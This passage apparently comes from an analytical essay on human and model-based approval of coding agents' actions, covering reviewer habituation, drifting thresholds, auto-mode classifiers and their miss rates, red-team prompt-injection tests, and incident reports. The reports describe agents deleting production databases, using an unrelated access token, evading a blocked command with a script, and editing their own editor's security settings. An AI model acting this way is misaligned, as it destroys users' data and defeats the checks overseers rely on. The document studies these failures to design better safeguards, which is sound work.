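Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls, or individual agent actions, from the interface other companies use to access its models. Claude classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as having a person in the loop, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible. This is reassuring about the average action, but it means that experience with irreversible actions builds up slowly. At that rate, a developer whose agent took 200 actions a week would need about three and a half years to collect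 300 irreversible ones. Even if all 300 were harmless, the rule of three would still allow a harm rate as high as 1%.

### Four hundred reviewers of agents' code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base, and a reviewer can approve it, request changes or only comment. These reviews are not permission prompts, because they happen after the agent has written the code, but they show how the same people judge agents' work over time.

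The study used public data from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity. It covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025, by the 400 reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. It grouped the reviews into tenths by the reviewer's experience.

| Measure | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
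| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and line comments fell by 22%. Excluding comment-only reviews, the approval rate rose from 71% to 88%. A learned rule with an 85% threshold would therefore have required human approval based on the early record but not the late one.

The comparison between tenths pools all the reviews, so people who reviewed more have more influence on the result. Yu and colleagues also compared the earlier and later parts of each person's record and found that approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Giving each reviewer equal weight changed this result very little. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. The shift is very unlikely to be due to chance, but for a typical reviewer it was less than half the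 increase in the pooled comparison.

Yu and colleagues looked for other explanations. The median size of the pull requests stayed about the same, which makes it less likely that later ones were easier, although a short change can be harder to judge than a long one. They also estimated the effects of experience and calendar date separately for 343 reviewers and found that approval tracked experience. This result is less convincing than it sounds, because a reviewer's experience always increases with the date, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews from which to separate the two effects.

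The shift also varied between agents. It was 9.1 percentage points for GitHub Copilot (95% interval 5.8 to 12.3), while the intervals for Devin, Codex and Cursor all included zero. But among people who had reviewed more than one agent, Yu and colleagues found increases of between 8.7 and 9.8 points for Copilot, Devin and Codex. This is more consistent with a change in how reviewers treat agents in general than with an improvement in one product, although the comparison used only 75 reviewer-agent pairs.

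### The comparison with human-written code

Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects to test whether reviewers had become more lenient overall. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of human-written pull requests and 30.7% of agent-written ones. By June, the approval rate for human-written requests had fallen to 29.1%, about ten percentage points below the rate for agent-written ones. The gap was even larger in July, but that month's data include only 207 reviews of human-written code.

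General leniency would have raised both approval rates, so the comparison is evidence against it. But nobody has explained why approval of human-written code fell. Developers may have given routine changes to agents and kept the difficult ones for themselves. That would have made agents' pull requests easier to approve and people's harder, even if reviewers were as careful as before. The comparison also uses monthly data on groups of reviewers, because too few individuals had done enough reviews of both kinds for a direct test.

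Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rates rose by more than ten percentage points left 0.48 fewer line comments per review than before. Reviewers whose rates barely changed left slightly more. The researchers argue that reviewers who had only gained confidence in the agents would have approved more often but inspected the code just as closely.

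The number of comments depends on the quality of the code as well as how carefully the reviewer reads it, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if she read every line. The median time before a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues, but the data don't show how long anyone spent reading.

Code quality matters most here, but the study did not measure it. Suppose a reviewer never rejects good code, and she approves 71% of the changes she gives a verdict on in one period and 88% in a later one. This could happen in two ways.

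| | Code improves | Attention falls |
|---|---|---|
| Bad changes, early | 29% | 29% |
| Bad changes, late | 12% | 29% |
| Bad changes she catches, early | 100% | 100% |
| Bad changes she catches, late | 100% | 41% |
| Approval rate, late | 88% | 88% |
| Bad changes among those approved, late | 0% | 19% |

Only the last row matters for safety, and it requires a record of what happened to the code after approval. Some habituation seems likely, because without it the agents' code would have had to improve for comments and approvals to change this much. But all the agents in the study received updates during 2025, so it is quite possible that their code did improve, and the study can't show how much of the change came from habituation and how much from better code.

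### Normalization of deviance

A reviewer can also approve more than she should while paying full attention, because her standards have loosened. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets had failed and let hot gas escape. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings after flights for years.

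Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, concludes that the Challenger accident resulted from mistake rather than misconduct. The presidential commission that investigated it had suggested that managers under schedule pressure knowingly broke safety rules, and Vaughan believed this until she read the original documents. She found that actions that looked like violations had followed NASA's procedures, and that managers and engineers had made the decisions together.

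Engineers found unexpected O-ring damage and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it, decided the risk was acceptable and set a numerical limit for the damage. When the next mission returned safely, that decision became a precedent for accepting similar damage. This sequence repeated from launch to launch, and the engineers accepted more and more damage over time, which Vaughan calls "an incremental descent into poor judgment".

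Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that the warning signs were easy to discount because they were mixed, weak or routine. A damaged joint might be followed by several flights without damage, or the damage might have an unusual cause that seemed unlikely to recur. When damage became frequent, its regularity seemed to show that the shuttle was working as expected. The commission noted that 24 launches without a failure had strengthened NASA's confidence. By the method in the mathematics section, that record rules out only failure rates above about 12% per launch.

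Vaughan also found that reviews shrank as they moved up to senior officials, from thick packages of engineering charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level to two pages and ten minutes at the top. An approval history loses detail in a similar way when it records a difficult decision only as "approved".

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has applied the idea of normalization of deviance to people who approve agents' actions. He gave a talk on the idea in 2017 and returned to it in an interview with The Register, which The Next Web covered in *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*. He compares approvers to a nurse who responds to every alarm on her first day but, after weeks of false alarms, eventually misses a real emergency. He thinks people who are repeatedly asked to approve actions do the job well at first but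 soon do it poorly. Clubic, a French technology site, adds that the decline goes unnoticed for longer when no serious incident forces a correction.

Brandwine's account fits the experiments on approval, but neither report includes data from Amazon. The nurse he describes is closer to a case of habituation than to Vaughan's engineers, who examined the damage carefully and then judged it by a standard that had shifted. The difference affects the remedy, because fewer prompts might help a reviewer who has stopped reading but would not help one who reads everything and has come to accept too much.

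### How a learned threshold could drift

A learned threshold can repeat the pattern at NASA even if nobody makes an obviously bad decision. Suppose a system auto-approves 800 actions a month, all equally likely to cause harm. The chance of harm per action starts at 1 in 100,000, and after each month without harm, the system relaxes its threshold enough to double that chance.

| Month | Chance of harm per action | Chance that this month is clean | Chance that every month so far is clean |
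|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 50,000 | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 1 in 25,000 | 97% | 95% |
| 4 | 1 in 12,500 | 94% | 89% |
| 5 | 1 in 6,250 | 88% | 78% |
| 6 | 1 in 3,125 | 77% | 60% |
| 7 | 1 in 1,560 | 60% | 36% |

For a possible loss of $10,000 and an attentive reviewer, the earlier cost rule allowed auto-approval only when the chance of harm was below 1 in 20,000. The system exceeds that limit in month 4, and there is an 89% chance that nothing has gone wrong by the end of that month. It is more likely than not to get through six months without harm, and it starts the seventh at 64 times the original risk.

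A month of 800 clean actions rules out only harm rates above about 1 in 270. Clean months would look much the same at any setting in the table, though each one appears to justify the latest change. A system that required direct evidence would need about 37,500 clean actions at the same level of risk before moving to 1 in 12,500, which would take nearly four years at 800 actions a month.

The drift gets worse if the system counts its own decisions as approvals. In the example week, the developer had approved 49 of 50 edits, and two further denials were enough to bring the prompts back. Suppose the system then auto-approves 50 edits a week for ten weeks and adds them all to the record. The record now shows 549 approvals out of 550, although the developer made none of the 500 added decisions, and it takes 28 denials to bring the rate below 95%. A system should therefore record human verdicts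 separately from actions that went ahead without complaint.

Forgetting old decisions helps a threshold follow real changes of mind, but it can also hide this kind of slippage. As old refusals lose weight, the evidence of the original standard disappears, and the model treats the new standard as the developer's preference. A designer can archive the early decisions and measure how far the threshold has moved from its starting point, as well as from last month's setting.

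NASA's engineers inspected the O-rings after each flight, but a developer may never look at an auto-approved action. A system that loosens its threshold therefore needs another way to detect damage that has not yet caused a failure. Actions the user undoes, failed tests and attempts a sandbox blocks could serve as early warnings.

### Telling slippage from earned trust

Earned trust, habituation and normalization of deviance can all raise the approval rate, but they should affect other measures differently. The table shows what we would expect if only one of them were operating.

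| Record | Earned trust | Habituation | Normalization of deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved actions that someone later has to reverse | Same or fewer | More | More, perhaps after a delay |
| Planted requests that are obviously harmful | She refuses them | She approves many | She refuses most |
| An old request that she once refused, with no new facts | She refuses it again | She may approve it without reading | She reads it and approves it |
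| Reasons for loosening a rule | New checks or good results | Often none | Earlier exceptions that caused no trouble |

The third row requires a test that these records do not include. The system could occasionally show the developer a borderline request she refused months ago, without telling her the earlier verdict, and ask for her decision and a brief reason. Unlike planted harmful commands, which test whether she is paying attention, these requests would test whether her standards have changed. If her verdict changed, the system should not treat her new approvals as more evidence of the same preference, though the change would not prove that she is now wrong, since she may have been too cautious before.

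Reversals are the easiest of these to collect, because version control already records when someone undoes a change. If the share of approved actions that needed reversing doubled from 2% to 4%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 1,140 approved actions from each period, or roughly six weeks of work per period at 200 actions a week. That is practical for ordinary mistakes but would take far too long for rare and serious harm. Reversals also depend on someone noticing the problem.

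### Auto mode and Auto-review

Anthropic and OpenAI responded to these habits by replacing most approval prompts with a model reviewer instead of fitting a threshold to each person's answers.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code allows read-only tools and actions that match the user's narrow allow-rules without further checks. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, where version control makes the changes easy to inspect. A classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

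The classifier's first stage quickly gives a yes-or-no answer and errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage uses written reasoning to assess the same information and makes the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. It also does not receive the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions.

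The second stage trades some safety for fewer interruptions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage raised the share of overeager actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, and the share of synthetic attempts to leak data that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%.

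The 17% comes from 52 actions, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. All 52 came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who already review every action carefully.

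In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as consent to overwrite the project's history with a forced push. In other cases, it gave too much weight to the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session. A model reviewer can therefore make the same mistake as a learned threshold, by treating approval of one action as approval of a more dangerous one.

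When a user enters auto mode, Anthropic's Claude Code suspends saved approval rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as those allowing all shell commands or all `python` commands. Otherwise, the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply, and the broad ones are restored if the user leaves auto mode.

In effect, Anthropic accepts a user's past approvals of specific, limited actions but disregards those that cover almost anything. A learned threshold could do the same by ignoring approvals so broad that the person could not have known what she was allowing. Anthropic warns that its list of broad rules will always be incomplete.

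Codex's Auto-review covers a smaller share of actions because it judges only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim that sessions stop for approval roughly 200 times less often.

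The two companies' published error rates come from different tests, so they do not show which reviewer is better.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions blocked | 0.4% of harmless actions | About 0.9% of requests to leave the sandbox |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attacks missed | 5.7% of synthetic data leaks | 0.7% of synthetic prompt injections |

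A prompt injection attack hides instructions in material the agent reads. The figure for Auto-review covers attempts to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI included deletions and tampering with data, the share missed rose to 9.8%, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the extra misses too minor to block. They also found that attackers could sometimes mislead the reviewer. Auto-review offers no protection against harm the agent does inside the sandbox.

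Outside testers have tried to defeat both systems. Anthropic gave Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, two weeks to attack auto mode with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

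Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, compared with 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of Anthropic's result. The Codex results are better evidence for model reviewers, because 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review.

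A model reviewer's standards can drift if its developers adjust it to reduce complaints, even though the model does not tire. OpenAI measured how often Auto-review accepts requests that users had approved, and it continues to monitor how often users override Auto-review's refusals. If developers treated every disagreement with a user as an error, careless approvals would influence the reviewer. A fixed set of dangerous test cases helps prevent this, because a more permissive version would miss more of them.

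### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared manual approval and auto mode in real use. The comparison used sessions from May and June 2026 that an automated safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 out of 10 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A severity of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level that Anthropic tested.

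These are shares of flagged sessions, and the safety system may not flag the two kinds equally often. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the system flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 with auto mode. Then 63 manual approval sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be seriously harmful, so auto mode would look slightly worse. The two counts would be equal if the system flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions. If it flagged auto mode sessions less often than manual approval sessions, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the published figures suggest. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

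Users also chose their mode at the time, possibly to suit the task. Team and enterprise customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, but this could be because auto mode helps or because busier developers adopted it first. In manual sessions, a broad allow-rule may have let a harmful action through without a person approving it, so the 6.3% is not purely a measure of human judgement. The model that scored the sessions might also misjudge what a user has authorized in some of the same ways as the classifier.

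Even so, the comparison supports the same conclusion as Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Because the two have different weaknesses, together they make it likely that auto mode is safer than typical human approval. Neither compares auto mode with a careful reviewer or with a threshold learned from that reviewer's decisions.

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, already the default in Claude Code on its individual and team plans, would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, from version 2.1.283 onward.

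As fewer people answer routine prompts, there will be less data for learning a personal threshold. The remaining decisions will come mostly from people who chose manual approval, or from unusual moments when the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent. A rule trained on those decisions might not suit everyone else's everyday work.

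## Damage reports and the limits that learning may not relax

Usage records are useful for counting approvals and refusals but show little about how harm happens. Public damage reports are less useful for counting but show more about the harm, because they often come from the people affected, who describe what the agent did, what they had allowed beforehand and whether they got their data back.

### A collection of 290 reports

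*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Most (205) were GitHub issues, where users report software faults. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the National Vulnerability Database. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They classed 158 reports as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact.

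The researchers read 100 reports and defined a set of labels for the causes. An AI agent then labelled all 290 reports, and the researchers compared its labels with their own for the first 100 and reviewed its output by hand. A report could have several causes. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, failures in the software around the model to 218, and user review to 105.

Of those 105 reports, 80 involved auto-approval and 31 involved approval prompts that gave the user too little information, so six involved both. According to Zhong and colleagues, users in the first group had turned on a mode that skips every prompt because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds per session. Neither category is about thresholds learned from a user's answers.

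The second group includes a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. In another example, Codex asked to run a dense one-line script that replaced a word in a file outside the project. The menu included an option not to ask again for `sed -i`, a command that rewrites files in place. Choosing that option to approve one small replacement could also allow far larger edits later without a prompt.

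These 80 reports can't show how often approval fails, because nobody knows how many sessions there were in total. They also can't show whether a session without prompts is more or less likely to lead to a report than one with prompts. Auto-approval was involved in 28% of the reports. Assuming the others all came from sessions with prompts, a session without prompts would be about 3.4 times as likely to lead to a report if 10% of all sessions ran that way, but only 0.4 times as likely if half did.

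People also report dramatic losses more readily than small ones, and they can't report harm they never notice. Where reports indicated when the user noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately and 8% never did. Most of the unnoticed cases are leaks of secrets that security researchers found, so the true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher. Where reports indicated whether recovery was possible, 40% of the damage was at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% was easy to undo.

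### A deletion the developer agreed to

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a site with free data engineering courses. In early 2026 he used Claude Code to set up a second site on the same cloud infrastructure, and lost the first site's production database. He describes this in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*.

Both sites used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a state file. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform on the new one planned to create about a hundred resources instead of five or six. Claude Code was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it had already started creating them when he stopped it.

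Grigorev then asked the agent to delete the duplicates, but to leave production alone and show him a list first. While it worked, he copied over an archive containing the old state file, and the agent unpacked it into its working folder. Terraform's record now pointed to the real site. The agent suggested running `terraform destroy` instead of deleting items one at a time, and Grigorev thought this made sense.

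The harmful command came from the same agent, in the same folder and for the same stated purpose as what Alexey had just allowed. Only the state file had changed. A reader of his newsletter later asked whether a check before deletions would have helped. Someone, apparently Alexey himself, replied that the deletion would most likely still have happened, because he saw the command and "was fine with it".

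No source attributes this loss to a learned threshold, but the case shows a limit of learning from approvals. A rule that perfectly predicted Grigorev's answer would have let the command run, and judged by his verdict at the time, this would not have counted as a false allow. Ou's model takes the repository's state as input, so the new state file might have triggered a request for approval, but Grigorev would probably have said yes.

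Deleting the database also deleted the automatic backups he was relying on. Amazon Web Services, his cloud provider, had kept a hidden copy and took 24 hours to restore it. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that the coder recovered the data with Amazon's help, and quotes his admission that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". However, the AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database describes the data as lost (*AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data*, 2026). A count of permanent losses based on such summaries would wrongly include this case.

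### A deletion nobody saw coming

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had been doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume.

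The agent searched for an access token, a string that works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. It also let the holder delete volumes at Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had requested a deletion, and neither the agent nor Railway's interface prompted for confirmation. Crane does not say which approval settings Cursor was using.

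Unlike Grigorev, Crane had not recently approved similar deletions. The only earlier permission he describes is the token, which he had intended for something much less dangerous. A system that treated volume deletion as its own action type would have had no approval history for it, which is a good reason to ask. But the command was a web request made with `curl`, a general-purpose tool, so a system that grouped actions by program name could have given it the same score as a harmless request to read a web page.

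At first Crane could restore only a three-month-old backup, and his customers had to serve people whose bookings had disappeared. Railway later recovered everything. In Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company explains that it keeps separate off-site copies in case of disasters. Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that Crane confirmed the recovery.

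Crane claims that Railway's tokens could not be restricted at all, while Abdelwahab writes that narrower ones existed but the set-up process made it too easy to choose full access. They agree that Railway's interface for programs deleted the volume immediately. Someone who deleted it on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind. Railway knew of this difference. Eleven days earlier, on 13 April, another customer had deleted a volume through the same interface, and an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window covered only the website.

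*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), published on a Russian security site, reports a case that ended worse: Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

### What learning should not be able to relax

In the first case the person's approval was mistaken, and in the second there was no relevant approval to learn from. More data of the same kind would not have helped in either case, and the rule of three limits what any clean record could show about harm this rare. A few kinds of action therefore need hard limits, like Hedwig's enforced constraints. These limits can be blocks, prompts or compulsory delays.

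Irreversible deletion belongs on the list because of cases like these two. The list should also include overwriting, because writes made up 44% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues analysed, compared with 39% for deletions. Agents replaced source code with placeholders and emptied files without deleting the files themselves.

Sending secrets outside made up the remaining 17%. A backup can't undo this damage, because the recipient still has the secret. The owner can cancel a leaked password, but only after noticing the leak. Anthropic now has a category of actions, called hard denials, that auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve, and it includes sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

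Changing access rights is dangerous because it makes later actions more powerful. Anthropic describes an employee who asked Claude for read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and auto mode blocked the change. If a learned rule had allowed it, each later command could have done far more damage than similar commands in the approval history.

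An agent should also never be able to change the approval rules. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents changing the security settings of the user's editor, which was possible because the settings were ordinary project files. A system that treats such a change as a source edit may auto-approve it because hundreds of earlier edits were harmless, and the agent then no longer needs approval for anything the new settings permit. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, accepts rule changes only from the user.

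### Reversibility, destination or total effect

The simplest way to define a hard limit is to list forbidden commands, but another command can usually do the same harm. In 52 of the 290 reports, a filter failed because it judged the text of a command instead of its effect. Grigorev recalls a post about a Codex agent that could not run `rm -rf`, the usual command for deleting a folder, and wrote a Python script that did the same thing.

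A limit based on reversibility depends on whether someone could undo the effect. This varies with the circumstances as well as the command. `git reset --hard` does little harm in a folder with no unsaved work and can destroy a day's work in another, so Anthropic now gives its classifier the state of the repository before such a command runs. Reversibility is also easy to overestimate. Grigorev thought a nightly backup protected him and learned that it didn't when he tried to use it.

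Destination matters most for data that leaves the system. Anthropic's classifier checks whether the target of a push is public, private or trusted, because sending code to a public repository leaks it, while sending it to the team's own is routine. A destination limit can also distinguish test systems from production ones. In Grigorev's case, however, the command's text didn't show its target, so a useful check would have had to read the state file just before the command ran. A destination limit can also miss the wrong data going to the right recipient, as in the invoice example.

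The third approach limits the total effect over a period, such as the number of files deleted in an hour or the money spent in a day. The earlier cost rule doesn't limit this total because it applies to each action separately. A deletion that risks $10 may pass that rule, but an agent that repeats the same mistake 1,000 times in a loop could cause a $10,000 loss. A cap of 20 deletions would limit the loss to $200 before someone had to review the agent's actions.

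Here is how each limit might have handled two of these cases and two actions that auto mode stopped inside Anthropic. The ten-item cap is illustrative.

| Action | Reversibility | Destination | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grigorev: destroy everything in the state file | Stops it if the system knows the backups will go too | Stops it if the system reads the new state file | Stops it, with about a hundred resources |
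| Crane: delete one storage volume | Stops it | Stops it if the system recognizes the volume as production | Allows it, as a single item |
| Anthropic: publish an internal report on a public site | Stops it | Stops it | Allows it, as a single file |
| Anthropic: kill processes in about 2,000 groups of running programs | Stops it if the work cannot resume | May allow it, since the target is internal | Stops it |

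A limit based on reversibility covers the most cases but requires the most knowledge about the system. A limit based on destination is easier to check and is the best way to limit leaks. A cap on total effect is a sensible addition because it needs almost no judgement about individual actions, but it cannot stop a single catastrophic step. A cap of 100 deletions an hour still permits 2,400 a day, so a designer might set both hourly and daily caps.

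### Sandboxes, backups, delays and expiry

Other safeguards, such as sandboxes, reduce the damage when the approval rule gets an action wrong. Grigorev concludes that an agent working on a test system should have no route to production, because a capable agent can get around a forbidden command. He still kept both of his sites in one cloud account, since separate accounts seemed too much work for one person. A sandbox can also be too strict in some ways and too loose in others. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of poorly fitted sandboxes, including some that blocked test suites and some that let agents delete the project files inside them.

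Backups reduce the loss, so the approval rule can allow a higher chance of harm. Suppose a deletion would cost $10,000 without a backup and $100 with one. Under the cost rule, the backup raises the acceptable chance of harm from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200. But if the backup has a 5% chance of failing, the expected loss is 0.05 × $10,000 + 0.95 × $100 = $595, and the limit tightens to about 1 in 1,190. A designer should therefore loosen the limit only slightly for a backup that nobody has tried to restore.

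In both reconstructed cases, the backups that the customer could see disappeared with the data. Grigorev now exports a copy every night to separate storage, outside Terraform's control. His script can restore the copy to a working database, which he uses for experiments, so he regularly tests whether the backup works.

Delayed execution keeps the original data for a while after the agent deletes it. Railway now applies the 48-hour window to every deletion, including those made through its API. This would have been enough for Crane, who contacted the company within ten minutes. A delay uses some storage and can confuse people. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a customer describes repeating deletions because the volumes still appeared in the list. A delay also can't undo a leak, and it protects data only if someone notices the deletion in time and the agent can't end the waiting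 period itself.

YoloFS applies the same idea to files. It holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and asks for permission in advance only when the agent tries to reach sensitive files, because reading a secret cannot be undone. Zhong and colleagues tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In eight, the agent saw the list of changed files and reversed the damage itself. In the other three, it treated the damage as normal, and the original files survived only because the user had not yet approved the changes. A user who approved the final list without reading it would have lost the originals.

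On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS averaged 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and both completed nearly all the tasks. A script answered every prompt by allowing the action and chose "don't ask again" where it could, so the tests measured the number of prompts and not the quality of review. YoloFS also covers only local files, so it could not have held back a deletion on Railway's servers.

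Expiry dates limit how long an old approval can do harm. In one of the 290 reports, a user turned off Cursor's delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. If the protection had come back on after the clean-up, the user would have had to decide again before the later deletion. Short-lived access tokens, which Railway issues through its newer connection for agents, limit harm in the same way. The token in the PocketOS case was long-lived and had been left in a file.

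An expiry date would not have helped Grigorev, whose permission to delete was probably recent. His approval needed to expire when the resources it covered changed. A programmer on Hacker News describes interfaces that do this. A dangerous request first returns a list of everything it would change, with a code that authorizes only those changes. If the resources change in the meantime, the code stops working and the person must approve a new list. With such an interface, Grigorev's approval to delete the duplicates could not have authorized deleting the real site.

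### Prompts that return and dangers nobody listed

One objection to hard limits is that they bring back the prompts that adaptive thresholds are supposed to remove. Zhong and colleagues link rigid policies to 130 of the reports. Some users responded to restrictive policies by turning protection off, including the Cursor user who then lost 90% of a project.

The limits add few prompts if they cover only rare actions, such as irreversible ones, rather than much of the ordinary work. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, requiring approval for the irreversible actions among the 170 that the count rule auto-approved in the example week would add one or two prompts, and the cut in prompts would shrink from 85% to 84%. If the system also wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless actions, the cut would be about 80%.

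The extra prompts may not help much, however. Grigorev would have approved the one he got, and several people on Hacker News argue that an agent would answer a confirmation question itself. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, for example by text message. That would prevent the agent from approving its own action, but a tired or mistaken person could still approve it. For deletions, a delay is often better than a prompt, because it interrupts nobody and still works when the person was wrong to agree.

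The other objection is that a list of dangers is always incomplete. Nobody at PocketOS had thought to forbid using a domain token to delete a database, but a token limited to domains would have prevented the deletion without anyone having to predict it. Permissions that list what an agent may reach are safer in this respect than rules that list what it may not do. Independent backups likewise protect against data loss from causes nobody considered.

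This reply is weaker for harm that leaves the data intact. In the invoice example, neither a backup nor a narrow token would have prevented the forbidden transfer. In such cases, the system still needs a careful person or a model reviewer to judge individual actions, and their judgement will sometimes fail.
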